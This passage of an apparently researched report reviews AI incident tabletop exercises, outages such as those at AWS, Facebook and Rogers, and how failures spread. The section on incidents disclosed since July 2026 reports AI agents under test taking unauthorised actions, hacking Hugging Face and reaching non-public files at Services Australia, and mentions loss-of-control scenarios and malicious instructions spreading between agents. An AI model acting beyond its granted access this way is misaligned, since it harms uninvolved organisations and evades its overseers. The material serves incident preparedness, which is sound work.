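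That second turn is cleverly designed. In the first, ministers can put pressure on one company that depends on them. The open model has no such company behind it, so plans that rely on persuading the developer stop working. RAND took away political leverage the players had been relying on, much as an organiser might cut their communications.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a run of ordinary cybercrime, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also depended on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and thought public funding and procurement contracts might give governments leverage to obtain more information. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful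 than a broad public alert or silence.

### The Army exercise and a loss-of-control simulation

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI TTX 2.0. They came from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. According to the Army's account, published on EIN Presswire as *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously and faster than human defenders can react.

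The organisers asked the executives which existing AI tools could help the defenders, and how to cope with old and mismatched networks. The Army planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. The exercise was closer to market research than to a rehearsal of a response, although the commander of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The previous exercise, held in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives, also produced a programme for adopting AI. Companies that sell security tools can explain what their tools do, but have little reason to discuss what happens when they fail.

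The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a simulation in April 2025 on the sidelines of a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along with a hint that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played China and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department.

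Players remain unsure whether control has been lost, so they must decide how much to do about something that may not have happened. In most of the other exercises, the harm is obvious from the start. The institute concluded that current crisis-response models may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute planned to use the results in further research on loss of control and human oversight.

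### Exercises inside AI companies

Much less is publicly known about what AI developers rehearse. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an October story by the news site Axios, says that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expect the trigger to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, internet access or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, provides for incident readiness exercises.

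According to Axios, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. A company can prepare thoroughly for that debate and still not know who would alert its engineers in an incident. The companies may well drill their engineers too, without telling journalists.

Companies that merely use AI seem to rarely rehearse for AI incidents. CIO Talk Network's *Rehearsing the AI Incident*, an invitation to a working session for executives, cites a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals. Only 8% said their company ran AI incident drills regularly, and nearly two thirds had never run one. These figures are a rough indication at best, because the invitation doesn't name the survey and promotes its own drill.

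### Why most exercises test policy

The table leaves out CISA's second exercise, whose scenario is not public, and the companies' internal ones.

| Exercise | Players and length | Spreading failure | Lost communications | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 experts; four hours | An incident in several stages | No | Players discuss returning a model to service |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants | Infrastructure weaknesses appear | None reported | None reported |
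| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Four runs of 11 to 14; two hours | Yes, worldwide | Raised by players in one run | Players ask for backup systems |
| RAND, Societal Warfare, 2025–26 | Seven runs; two hours | Influence campaign escalates to physical attacks | None reported | None reported |
| RAND, Viral Uplift, published April 2026 | Ten runs, 119 people in all; two hours | Yes, as a pandemic | None reported | None reported |
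| US Army, April 2026 | 14 executives, with officials; half a day | Continuous attacks across Army networks | None reported | None reported |
| RAND in Europe, published July 2026 | Three runs of 15 to 20 officials; two turns | A second model offers criminals the same abilities | None reported | Players discuss long-term reform |

Smith and colleagues at RAND chose a game format because, they argue, games are useful when people do not yet know which factors matter in a problem or how they relate. They also expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, so they want officials to have thought about some of these beforehand. Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so ministers can fit it into their schedules and the organisers can repeat it with very different people. Girven, who works on the same series at RAND, describes the exercises as a way to bring structured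 feedback to a field of policy that is still largely speculative.

Gathering 15 officials in a room is also far easier for a government than testing operations. Cabinet members don't revoke credentials or restore databases, and most of the systems in these scenarios belong to private companies. To test operations, an organiser would need a developer's engineers, its tools and a safe copy of its systems.

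Policy exercises are probably also less dominant than the published record suggests. Think tanks run them in order to publish. A company that learns from a functional exercise that its shutdown tool doesn't work has a strong reason to keep the result private, at least until it has fixed the tool.

The policy format can find gaps cheaply, before anyone has spent money on the wrong plan, and its findings are more credible when they recur across games. Players asked for faster attribution in all four Robot Insurgency runs and again in the Societal Warfare games, which used a different scenario. This finding calls for some caution, because the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity and prompted the Robot Insurgency players to discuss it, and people tend to ask for whatever they are denied in a scenario. Only one group worried about its communications, but that concern deserves extra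 attention because nothing in the published scenario summary had prompted it.

The measures players ask for are also untested. A group that calls for shutdown switches in every robot has found a problem, but nobody has shown that such switches would work or that attackers could not use them. RAND's plans for later runs would partly address this. Players might have rapid attribution from the start, or receive a finished playbook to criticise.

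NATO's Cyber Coalition, an operational exercise that ended in early December 2026, lasted seven days and involved some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries, most of them connecting from home. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that they defended digital versions of their own countries' infrastructure against a team of NATO hackers, who attacked the power grid and interfered with satellite communications while false and alarming news reports circulated. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its simulated grid for 10 or 15 minutes, which a discussion could not have revealed. In earlier years the teams had defended an imaginary ally, but this time national planners adapted NATO's storylines to their own systems. Ireland concentrated on energy because its electricity company had sent 18 people.

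NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise involved about 200 leaders on site in Tallinn and ran on a purpose-built simulated network. It did not deal with AI incidents, and Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, said that AI is not currently used in it, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026). An AI developer could use the same method on a much smaller scale, with one team and a copy of one system, in an afternoon.

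### The incidents disclosed since July 2026

Since July 2026, developers have disclosed many control incidents in which agents under test affected outside organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by October, according to TechRadar. The article's author puts the true number above 80 by his own tally. About half reached an outside party. Those affected include Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare statistics portal.

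That share is a poor measure of how often agents harm outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms a third party. Incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden. Even so, the disclosed cases are the best available check on the exercises, and they differ from the scenarios in several ways.

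The victims were often outsiders who had no part in the test. None of the published exercises casts a player as an organisation harmed by a developer's own evaluation. Such a player would see an intrusion and have no reason to suspect an AI company. Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, and about a week later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. An exercise could begin the same way, with a security team at an unconnected firm looking at strange log entries, and the players representing the developer could learn of the incident from the news.

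After the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the institute and GitHub worked together to remove what an agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute could not clean up alone because it didn't control the site or the users' accounts. An exercise's simulation cell therefore needs someone to play the platform, with its own priorities and lawyers.

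Security specialists told Axios that the developers had lacked the internal controls to detect these events as they happened (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with 26 people dead, so its players can't overlook the crisis. By contrast, an OpenAI agent first got into the Australian portal on 18 June, but the company didn't find out until a review in August. The agent had been looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

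OpenAI then took until 10 September to tell Services Australia, 84 days after the first access. It attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Responders have to choose between warning early, when they may be wrong, and checking the facts first, which delays the warning. A scenario can put players in this position by giving them incomplete facts and a victim who would want to know immediately.

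OpenAI emailed the warning to a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Services Australia passed the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later. Emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays in Canberra. The centre heard 89 days after the first access. TechRadar says logs are typically kept for 90 days, so an organisation that did this would have had one day left before its earliest evidence began to disappear.

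An exercise can rehearse both sides of that exchange with few resources. The developer's players must find a named person at the victim organisation and reach them through a channel that someone monitors. The victim's players receive an unexpected message saying that an AI has been in their systems, and must decide whether to believe it.

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six incident accounts that apparently did not include the Australian case. For security reasons, the framework sets a slower track for disclosing cases that affect third parties, though the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A scenario writer could schedule a company's transparency report for the afternoon of the exercise, while the company still cannot reach one victim by phone.

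## Failures that spread across several systems

Several published AI exercises include a problem that grows, but their scenarios rarely explain how it spreads from one system to the next. Responders need to know this because an action that stops one kind of spread can be useless against another.

### Cascades, shared causes and coincidences

In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another to fail, which may cause a third to fail. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from a shared cause without causing each other to fail, as when the tsunami at Fukushima cut the power to several reactors. Systems can also fail at the same time for unrelated reasons.

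Suppose an online shop's AI agent writes wrong prices into a database, and the billing system uses them to overcharge customers. This is a cascade, and disconnecting billing from the database stops it. If the agent and the billing system fail because both run in the same cloud region, disconnecting them doesn't help. The shop has to wait for the cloud provider or move both systems elsewhere. If the agent has received a bad update and the billing system has run out of disk space, two teams can fix the faults separately, and looking for a common cause wastes time.

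Whether a failure counts as common-cause or cascading depends partly on where one draws the system boundary. When a model provider goes down and fifty products stop working, the products have a common-cause failure, but if the provider is counted as one of the systems, the failure is a one-step cascade. Responders should ask what the link between two systems carries. Cutting the link helps if it carries something harmful, such as wrong data, excess traffic or an attacker's instructions. If it carries something the other system needs to run, responders need a substitute.

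Outages can be hard to classify even afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems simultaneously for 93 minutes. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

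The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a shared cause. In May, Anthropic had agreed to use all the capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" after the outage. However, it is unclear which partners it meant, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and none of the companies has linked the incidents. The coding tool Cursor, which runs on several providers' models, is a clearer case of a cascade because it blamed its own problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

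ChatGPT's failure could have been a coincidence. CircleID reports that nobody has demonstrated a shared upstream failure, and that Google had not acknowledged any Gemini incident that day. But OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, treats all four services as part of one event. Players given the same four alerts would probably make the same connection, so a scenario writer can use the alerts to test whether players check for a shared cause.

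### How far one failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade needs one number. Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then leads to r failures in the first round, r × r in the second, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 2 when r is 0.5 to 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the cascade may continue until there are no systems left to fail.

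The formula shows why early containment helps so much. If r is 0.9 and responders cut half the links at random before the failure spreads, r falls to 0.45 and the expected total drops from 10 to less than 2.

These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent events, then with r at 0.9 the first failure causes no others about 41% of the time. A minority of much larger cascades raises the average to 10.

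The model assumes that every failure has the same average effect, that failures spread independently, that the cascade never reaches the same system twice, and that nobody repairs anything while it spreads. A shared cloud or model provider breaks the first two assumptions. For example, a group of 100 systems might contain one model provider, 90 products that cannot run without it, and nine unrelated systems, each equally likely to fail first. The average number of direct further failures is 90 divided by 100, or 0.9, so the formula predicts an average total of 10. But 99 times out of 100, the first failure stays isolated. Once in 100 times, the provider fails and the 90 products go down with it, for a total of 91. The true average is 1.9, and every outage involves either one system or 91.

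The choice of first failure therefore matters more to a scenario writer than any average. A random fault in such a network makes a dull exercise, but a fault at the provider causes a large outage in a single step.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 was a cascade in conventional software rather than an AI incident. It is unusually useful because the company's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) documents most of it to the minute.

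The trouble began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Those services find it by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. A program called the Planner regularly produces new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them independently. Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was working unusually slowly through an old list. A second Enactor applied a much newer list and then started to delete outdated ones. The slow Enactor had checked only at the start that its list was current, so it overwrote the new list with the old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB with no address.

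AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more resilient, but two of them interfered with each other and caused the fault. The fault also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand.

| Start (Pacific time) | What failed, and why | Where people stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB becomes unreachable because its DNS record is empty | Engineers identify the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restore the DNS information by 2:25 |
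| 11:48 p.m. | EC2, which rents out virtual machines, loses track of its physical servers because its checks depend on DynamoDB; new machines cannot start | From 4:14 a.m. engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of the management system, which recovers by 5:28 |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system that connects new machines to the network faces a backlog; machines start but cannot communicate | Engineers reduce its load; delays return to normal by 10:36 |
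| 5:30 a.m. | Load balancers, which distribute traffic, test machines that have no network connection yet, and withdraw healthy capacity when the tests fail | Monitoring detects this at 6:52; engineers switch off the automatic withdrawal at 9:36 |
| 7:04 a.m. | Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, loses capacity because of the failed tests; callers to businesses that use AWS's call-centre service hear busy tones or silence | Engineers hold back less urgent Lambda work; capacity is sufficient by 11:27 and the backlog clears by 2:15 p.m. |

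DynamoDB was working again for customers by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the first fault. The whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m., and engineers restored the last affected clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service, at 4:05 the following morning. An exercise based on this outage would leave out most of it if the exercise ended when players fixed the first fault.

At 9:36, for example, engineers cut the link between the network delays and the load balancers by switching off automatic withdrawal. This restored healthy capacity and ended the increase in connection errors an hour before the network delays cleared. The engineers did not have to wait for the upstream problem to be resolved because the link was carrying false alarms and nothing required for the load balancers to work.

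When DynamoDB came back, the EC2 management system tried to re-register so many servers at once that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several measures before one worked. But EC2 machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so customers that did not need to start new ones could carry on, provided they did not depend on the other affected services. A realistic scenario should likewise leave some systems working and make players find out which.

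### How an AI incident can spread

A failure can spread most directly through a model that many products use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and built a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the established ties between companies. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest. The search started from 36 model providers, so it probably exaggerates how central they are. A concentrated network also shows only where a failure could spread widely.

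Failures have spread by this route in real outages, including Cursor's on 3 September. OpenAI's status pages describe another case, within a single company. A settings update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's interface for outside developers. OpenAI reports that reversing the update restored service, but that a separate bug in the deployment system then contributed to a second disruption.

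A model can also keep running but give wrong answers, which is harder to notice. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, a 2026 framework, lists the "silent model update", in which a provider changes a model's behaviour without announcing it. Products that worked one day may then misbehave the next, even though the companies that make them have changed nothing.

Switching to another provider's model may not help, because the second model may make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) put ten sets of test questions to 38 models, five times each. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more agreement than expected by chance. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing pairs of responses together, since texts with shared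 patterns compress better. The agreement score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a model that writes differently therefore appears to halve the excess agreement without removing it. Choosing one whose answers differ in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, which complicates the comparison. Both studies compared models in tests rather than in use, so they do not show how often a backup model has repeated a real failure. Still, the results give organisers good reason not to let players fix a wrong answer simply by switching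 providers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways failures can spread between agents. One agent may accept another's mistaken output as valid and build on it. Malicious instructions may copy themselves from agent to agent through ordinary messages, possibly changing form on the way. Harmful content may also sit in something the agents share, such as a tool registry, and reach agents that never communicate. Disconnecting agents from each other would work against the first two but not the third, which is closer to a common-cause failure.

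The evidence for this route comes mostly from experiments. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports on 250 runs with chains of two agents and 250 with chains of three, which together produced 1,250 responses. It also covers chains of five and seven agents. The researchers planted false facts in early responses and tracked whether later agents corrected, kept, weakened or amplified them. In the branching model, an agent that corrects errors lowers r, so adding an agent does not always make matters worse.

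Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict which arrangements of agents are most vulnerable. They measured how each agent responds to faulty input and combined the measurements into a forecast for the whole system. Across three base models, six ways of organising the agents and ten sets of tasks, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. A company could use these measurements to choose where a scenario's error starts, though the experiments tested only Qwen models on knowledge and reasoning tasks.

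There is little evidence outside the laboratory of agents spreading failures to each other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines a "cascade event" as a feedback loop or spreading failure among AI systems that moves too fast for human oversight, and compares it to a flash crash in financial markets. Its real-world example, from January 2026, involves OpenClaw agents and the site Moltbook, and shows agents coordinating without a central plan rather than causing each other to fail.

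Automated defences can make an outage worse, as happened at OpenAI on 23 July 2026. Routine maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers affected more network devices than intended and cut traffic to and from a region. Users had trouble with ChatGPT, Codex and other services from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers began moving traffic away at about 8:49, and the provider reversed the change. After an initial recovery at 11:16, the provider's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, switched on in additional regions and blocked traffic there. Engineers then had to have those protections lifted and network limits raised, and the last services recovered at about 2:26 p.m., according to OpenAI (2026).

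AWS's load balancers also reacted to a fault and made it worse. In both cases, a single automated defence responded to the side effects of an ordinary fault. A scenario could reasonably have two AI defenders trigger each other, for example when one company's agent blocks traffic and another's treats the block as an attack. Neither case involved this, so organisers should present it as hypothetical.

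Shared credentials and login services connect otherwise largely separate systems. During the Amazon outage, some Redshift customers in every AWS region lost access for about an hour and a half because the service checked their identity through Northern Virginia. In an incident at OpenAI, a temporary disruption overloaded the service that authorises ChatGPT requests, and automatic retries, caching and routing made the overload worse. OpenAI says that some users then could not log in to Codex or its developer platform. An agent that uses one stolen credential to enter several systems poses a different problem, because the login service is working normally when it lets the agent in. Responders who withdraw that credential will also lock out any legitimate software that uses it.

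Finally, users may leave a failed service and overload its rival. When ChatGPT went down on 3 September, more than an hour after Claude and Grok, some people on X suggested this had happened, ITPro reports. The timing fits, but OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error. There is better evidence that an influx of users can coincide with an outage. In March 2026, Claude failed while many people were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US defence establishment, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. Users reported nearly three times as many problems with Claude that month as in February, and the reports clustered around surges in demand and model releases, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But a service with more users also gets more reports, and these people left ChatGPT because of a boycott,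 not an outage. It is plausible but unproven that one provider's failure can bring down another this way.

### Building a cascade into a scenario

Organisers should map dependencies before they write any injects. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists such mapping among the priorities for limiting spread between systems. For each system, the map should record each dependency, how long the system can run without it, what could replace it and who has the authority to disconnect it. The map should also include the tools that responders use.

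The dependency map should extend at least two steps upstream. A company that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude may depend on the same site for both models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of a second SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Organisers can find some of these indirect links within seconds in the public dataset that Cen and colleagues compiled, such as ByteDance's use of OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. The dataset omits private deals, so organisers still have to ask suppliers. They can also, as Ticong suggests, temporarily remove the main model from one workflow to see whether staff can finish the job with the backup. This test can reveal problems before the exercise begins, such as nobody having a login for the backup.

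The players' actions should then change what happens. For the AI provider whose model leaks passwords, the organisers might choose four systems that depend on the model and write a rule for each.

| System | What happens if players shut the model down without preparing | What prevents it | Cost of preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging service | It stops choosing whom to wake | Switch to a fixed rota first | The leak continues for another five minutes |
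| Coding assistant | Engineers write the fix more slowly | Keep an isolated copy running | The copy may be compromised too |
| A hospital's triage tool | Nurses have no ranking of patients | Warn the hospital and let it change to manual triage | The leak continues for another twenty minutes |
| The hospital's bed-booking system | After thirty minutes it assigns beds from outdated rankings | The hospital disconnects it from the triage tool | Staff have to book beds by phone |

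A controller can run this with a clock and a sheet of paper. At each deadline, the controller releases the next inject only if the players have not taken the preventive step. The first three failures share a cause, the missing model. The fourth is a cascade from one hospital system to another, which the hospital can stop by cutting the link. Players who understand the difference will look for substitutes in the first three cases and try to cut the link in the fourth.

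The shutdown in this example also causes harm. Without this drawback, players are likely to choose the strongest measure available. Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre, while the most severe shuts down power or production and could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A company exercise hardly needs to go beyond the mildest class, since stopping even one model can leave a hospital without its triage tool.

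He also recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, and says that a compromised breaker should disconnect systems by default. That seems right for an experimental agent that nobody relies on, but for the hospital, disconnection is itself dangerous. The Amazon outage also shows how an automatic safeguard can remove healthy capacity. Players could decide in advance which systems should disconnect automatically and which should wait for a person.

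Reversing an update can cause similar trouble. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* includes cases in which a provider returns to an older model after an incident, nobody clearly owns the incident, or a customer's complaint gets stuck between two organisations. All three are easy to use as injects. For instance, the provider could restore last month's model and announce success just as a customer reports that its software no longer works with the restored model.

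Four or five systems are probably enough for a half-day exercise. Each needs someone who can answer questions about it, either among the players or in the simulation cell, and each adds messages that players have to read. With fifteen systems, players may spend the morning sorting alerts. That would be useful practice for an operations team, but executives would learn little about their own decisions.

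A long chain of failures can make a scenario implausible. If each of five independent steps has an even chance of happening, the chance of the whole sequence is about 3%, and players who notice this may stop taking the exercise seriously. A short chain can still cause wide damage if the first failure is at a shared provider. Organisers can also borrow links from documented outages, which sceptical players can look up. Thapa and colleagues sketch a short chain for an electricity grid, in which an attacker corrupts a source of documents, an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks routine. Nobody has observed that exact sequence, but each step is easy to believe.

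Players have nothing to decide in a scenario that begins with the power, the phones and every cloud provider already down. In the Amazon outage, engineers had choices because the failure was partial and kept changing. They had to decide which Lambda requests to delay, which servers to restart and when it was safe to lift the limits they had imposed. An organiser can give players similar choices by starting with one failed system and letting others fail only when the players miss a deadline or choose a containment step that takes those systems down.

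## Exercises in which responders lose their communications

A spreading failure can reach the tools responders use to talk to each other and to monitor and control their systems. Losing one of these tools is a different problem from losing another, and a backup that solves one problem may not help with the others. A single inject announcing that communications are down may therefore be too general to test how responders would handle each loss.

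### What responders can lose

In the simplest case, no channel works. Staff cannot phone, message or email each other, so they have to travel or act alone.

A channel may also keep working while an intruder reads it or writes in it. Responders can easily miss this kind of loss because their messages still arrive. *To OOB, or Not to OOB*, a blog post by the security company TrustedSec, recounts a case in which an attacker monitored the victim's email, learned from it about the outside specialists handling the incident, and targeted them. In September 2022, someone who had broken into Uber announced it in the company's Slack. According to TechTarget, CISA lists communicating over the affected network as a common mistake in incident response.

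Attackers can also make a phone unusable by flooding it with automated calls and texts. IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023) reports that Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's cyber division told a conference this had stopped some chief executives from using their personal phones to organise the recovery.

Sometimes responders can talk to each other but cannot see their logs, alarms or dashboards. Or they know what is wrong and agree on the fix, but cannot log in to the machine or open the tool they need to apply it. They may also lose contact with people outside the organisation, such as a regulator, a cloud provider, customers or the public.

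An out-of-band channel is a means of communication that does not depend on the systems affected by the incident. Network engineers also use the term for a separate route to their equipment. A satellite phone is out of band only in the first sense, because engineers cannot use it to restart a router. The table applies each loss to the AI provider whose model leaks passwords.

| Loss | Possible inject | What would help | What would not |
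|---|---|---|---|
| No channel works | Chat, email and office phones stop when players shut the model down | Mobile phones on an unaffected network; an agreed meeting place | A contact list stored in the email system |
| Someone is watching or falsifying messages | A stranger quotes a message from the response team's private chat | A new channel outside the company's systems, with identity checks | A second chat room on the same system |
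| No system data | The log viewer goes blank during a working conference call | Copies of the logs elsewhere; someone at the machine to read out its status | More phones |
| No access to controls | The login service fails before anyone has revoked the model's credentials | An emergency login that does not use that service | A better view of the leak |
| No contact with outsiders | The cloud provider accepts requests only through a portal that players cannot open | A named person's direct number | An internal conference line |

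### Facebook, October 2021

One mistake on 4 October 2021 took down Facebook's service and many of its diagnostic tools, and cut off its remote access to its data centres. The company published an engineering account the next day (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network, the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected every data centre. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug stopped the tool from working.

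Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that the rest of the internet uses to find the company's services. A server that cannot reach the data centres treats its own connection as faulty and stops advertising its location. This precaution is sensible when one site has a problem, but when the whole backbone went down, the servers at all the sites stopped advertising their locations. The rest of the internet could not find them, although they were still running.

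The two failures also shut out the engineers. The normal network to the data centres was down, and so was the out-of-band network, for reasons the company did not explain. Without DNS, many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk by one of the company's incident managers (Richard, 2022).

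Facebook had for years run large "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the global backbone. Engineers who disconnect one region can presumably still work through the others, so the drills had tested whether the service could survive a large failure but not whether engineers could still reach it.

The storms did help with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the storms with teaching its staff to bring the load back gradually. Engineers at the parent company, which was renamed Meta later that month, also found that they had lacked broad, end-to-end monitoring of their monitoring tools, according to @Scale (2023).

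### Rogers, July 2022

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed-line networks on 8 July 2022, cutting off more than 12 million customers for about a day. The consultancy Xona Partners reviewed the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. Its report, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), describes in unusual detail how the company's staff tried to reach each other.

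During an upgrade, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing data reached the core routers. The resulting flood of data crashed the routers within minutes. Mobile traffic, fixed-line traffic and the management network that engineers used for remote repairs all ran through this core. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another provider.

Rogers correctly put the outage in its most serious class, which requires a fully staffed emergency centre. But calling people in was difficult because most staff relied on the company's own mobile and internet services, which had failed, and it had only a few SIM cards from its competitors.

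| Time since the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | The chief technology officer contacts his counterparts at Bell and Telus and warns of possible cyberattacks |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency network |
| 4 hours 11 minutes | Rogers first informs customers, on Twitter |
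| 4 hours 42 minutes | Pelmorex, which distributes public emergency alerts, contacts Rogers after seeing media reports |
| Nearly 5 hours | Rogers sends competitors' SIM cards to remote sites |
| 6 hours 36 minutes | Rogers notifies the regulator |
| About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |

Rogers needed about nine more hours to find the cause of the outage after it started sending out SIM cards. Engineers initially lacked the error logs from the failed routers and had made several changes that night, so they investigated the wrong change first. With better phones, they could have assembled sooner, but they probably still would not have known which change to reverse.

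Rogers argued that it had notified the 9-1-1 companies as soon as its operations centre could communicate. The reviewers replied that the warning did not have to come from the operations centre, and concluded that Rogers either had no proper plan for such notifications or did not follow the one it had. The timeline supports the reviewers, because Rogers' technology chief had told the technology chiefs of Bell and Telus, two of the 9-1-1 companies, about the outage more than two and a half hours before Rogers sent the formal notice asking the companies to alert emergency call centres. US rules require such a notice within 30 minutes of discovery.

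Rogers' radio masts stayed on while its core network was down, so many customers' phones did not switch to a competitor's network for emergency calls. An organiser can copy this by giving players a phone that shows a signal but does not connect calls. Players may keep redialling for some time before they look for another channel.

Rogers had held incident drills before the outage, but these had not revealed that staff had no way to reach each other or that the operations centre had no backup connection. Afterwards, the company gave competitors' SIM cards to everyone on its response teams and ran several tabletop exercises. The CRTC review welcomed this but recommended going beyond tabletop exercises wherever possible. Rogers later confirmed that it had implemented all the recommended measures, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024).

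### Why counting backup channels misleads

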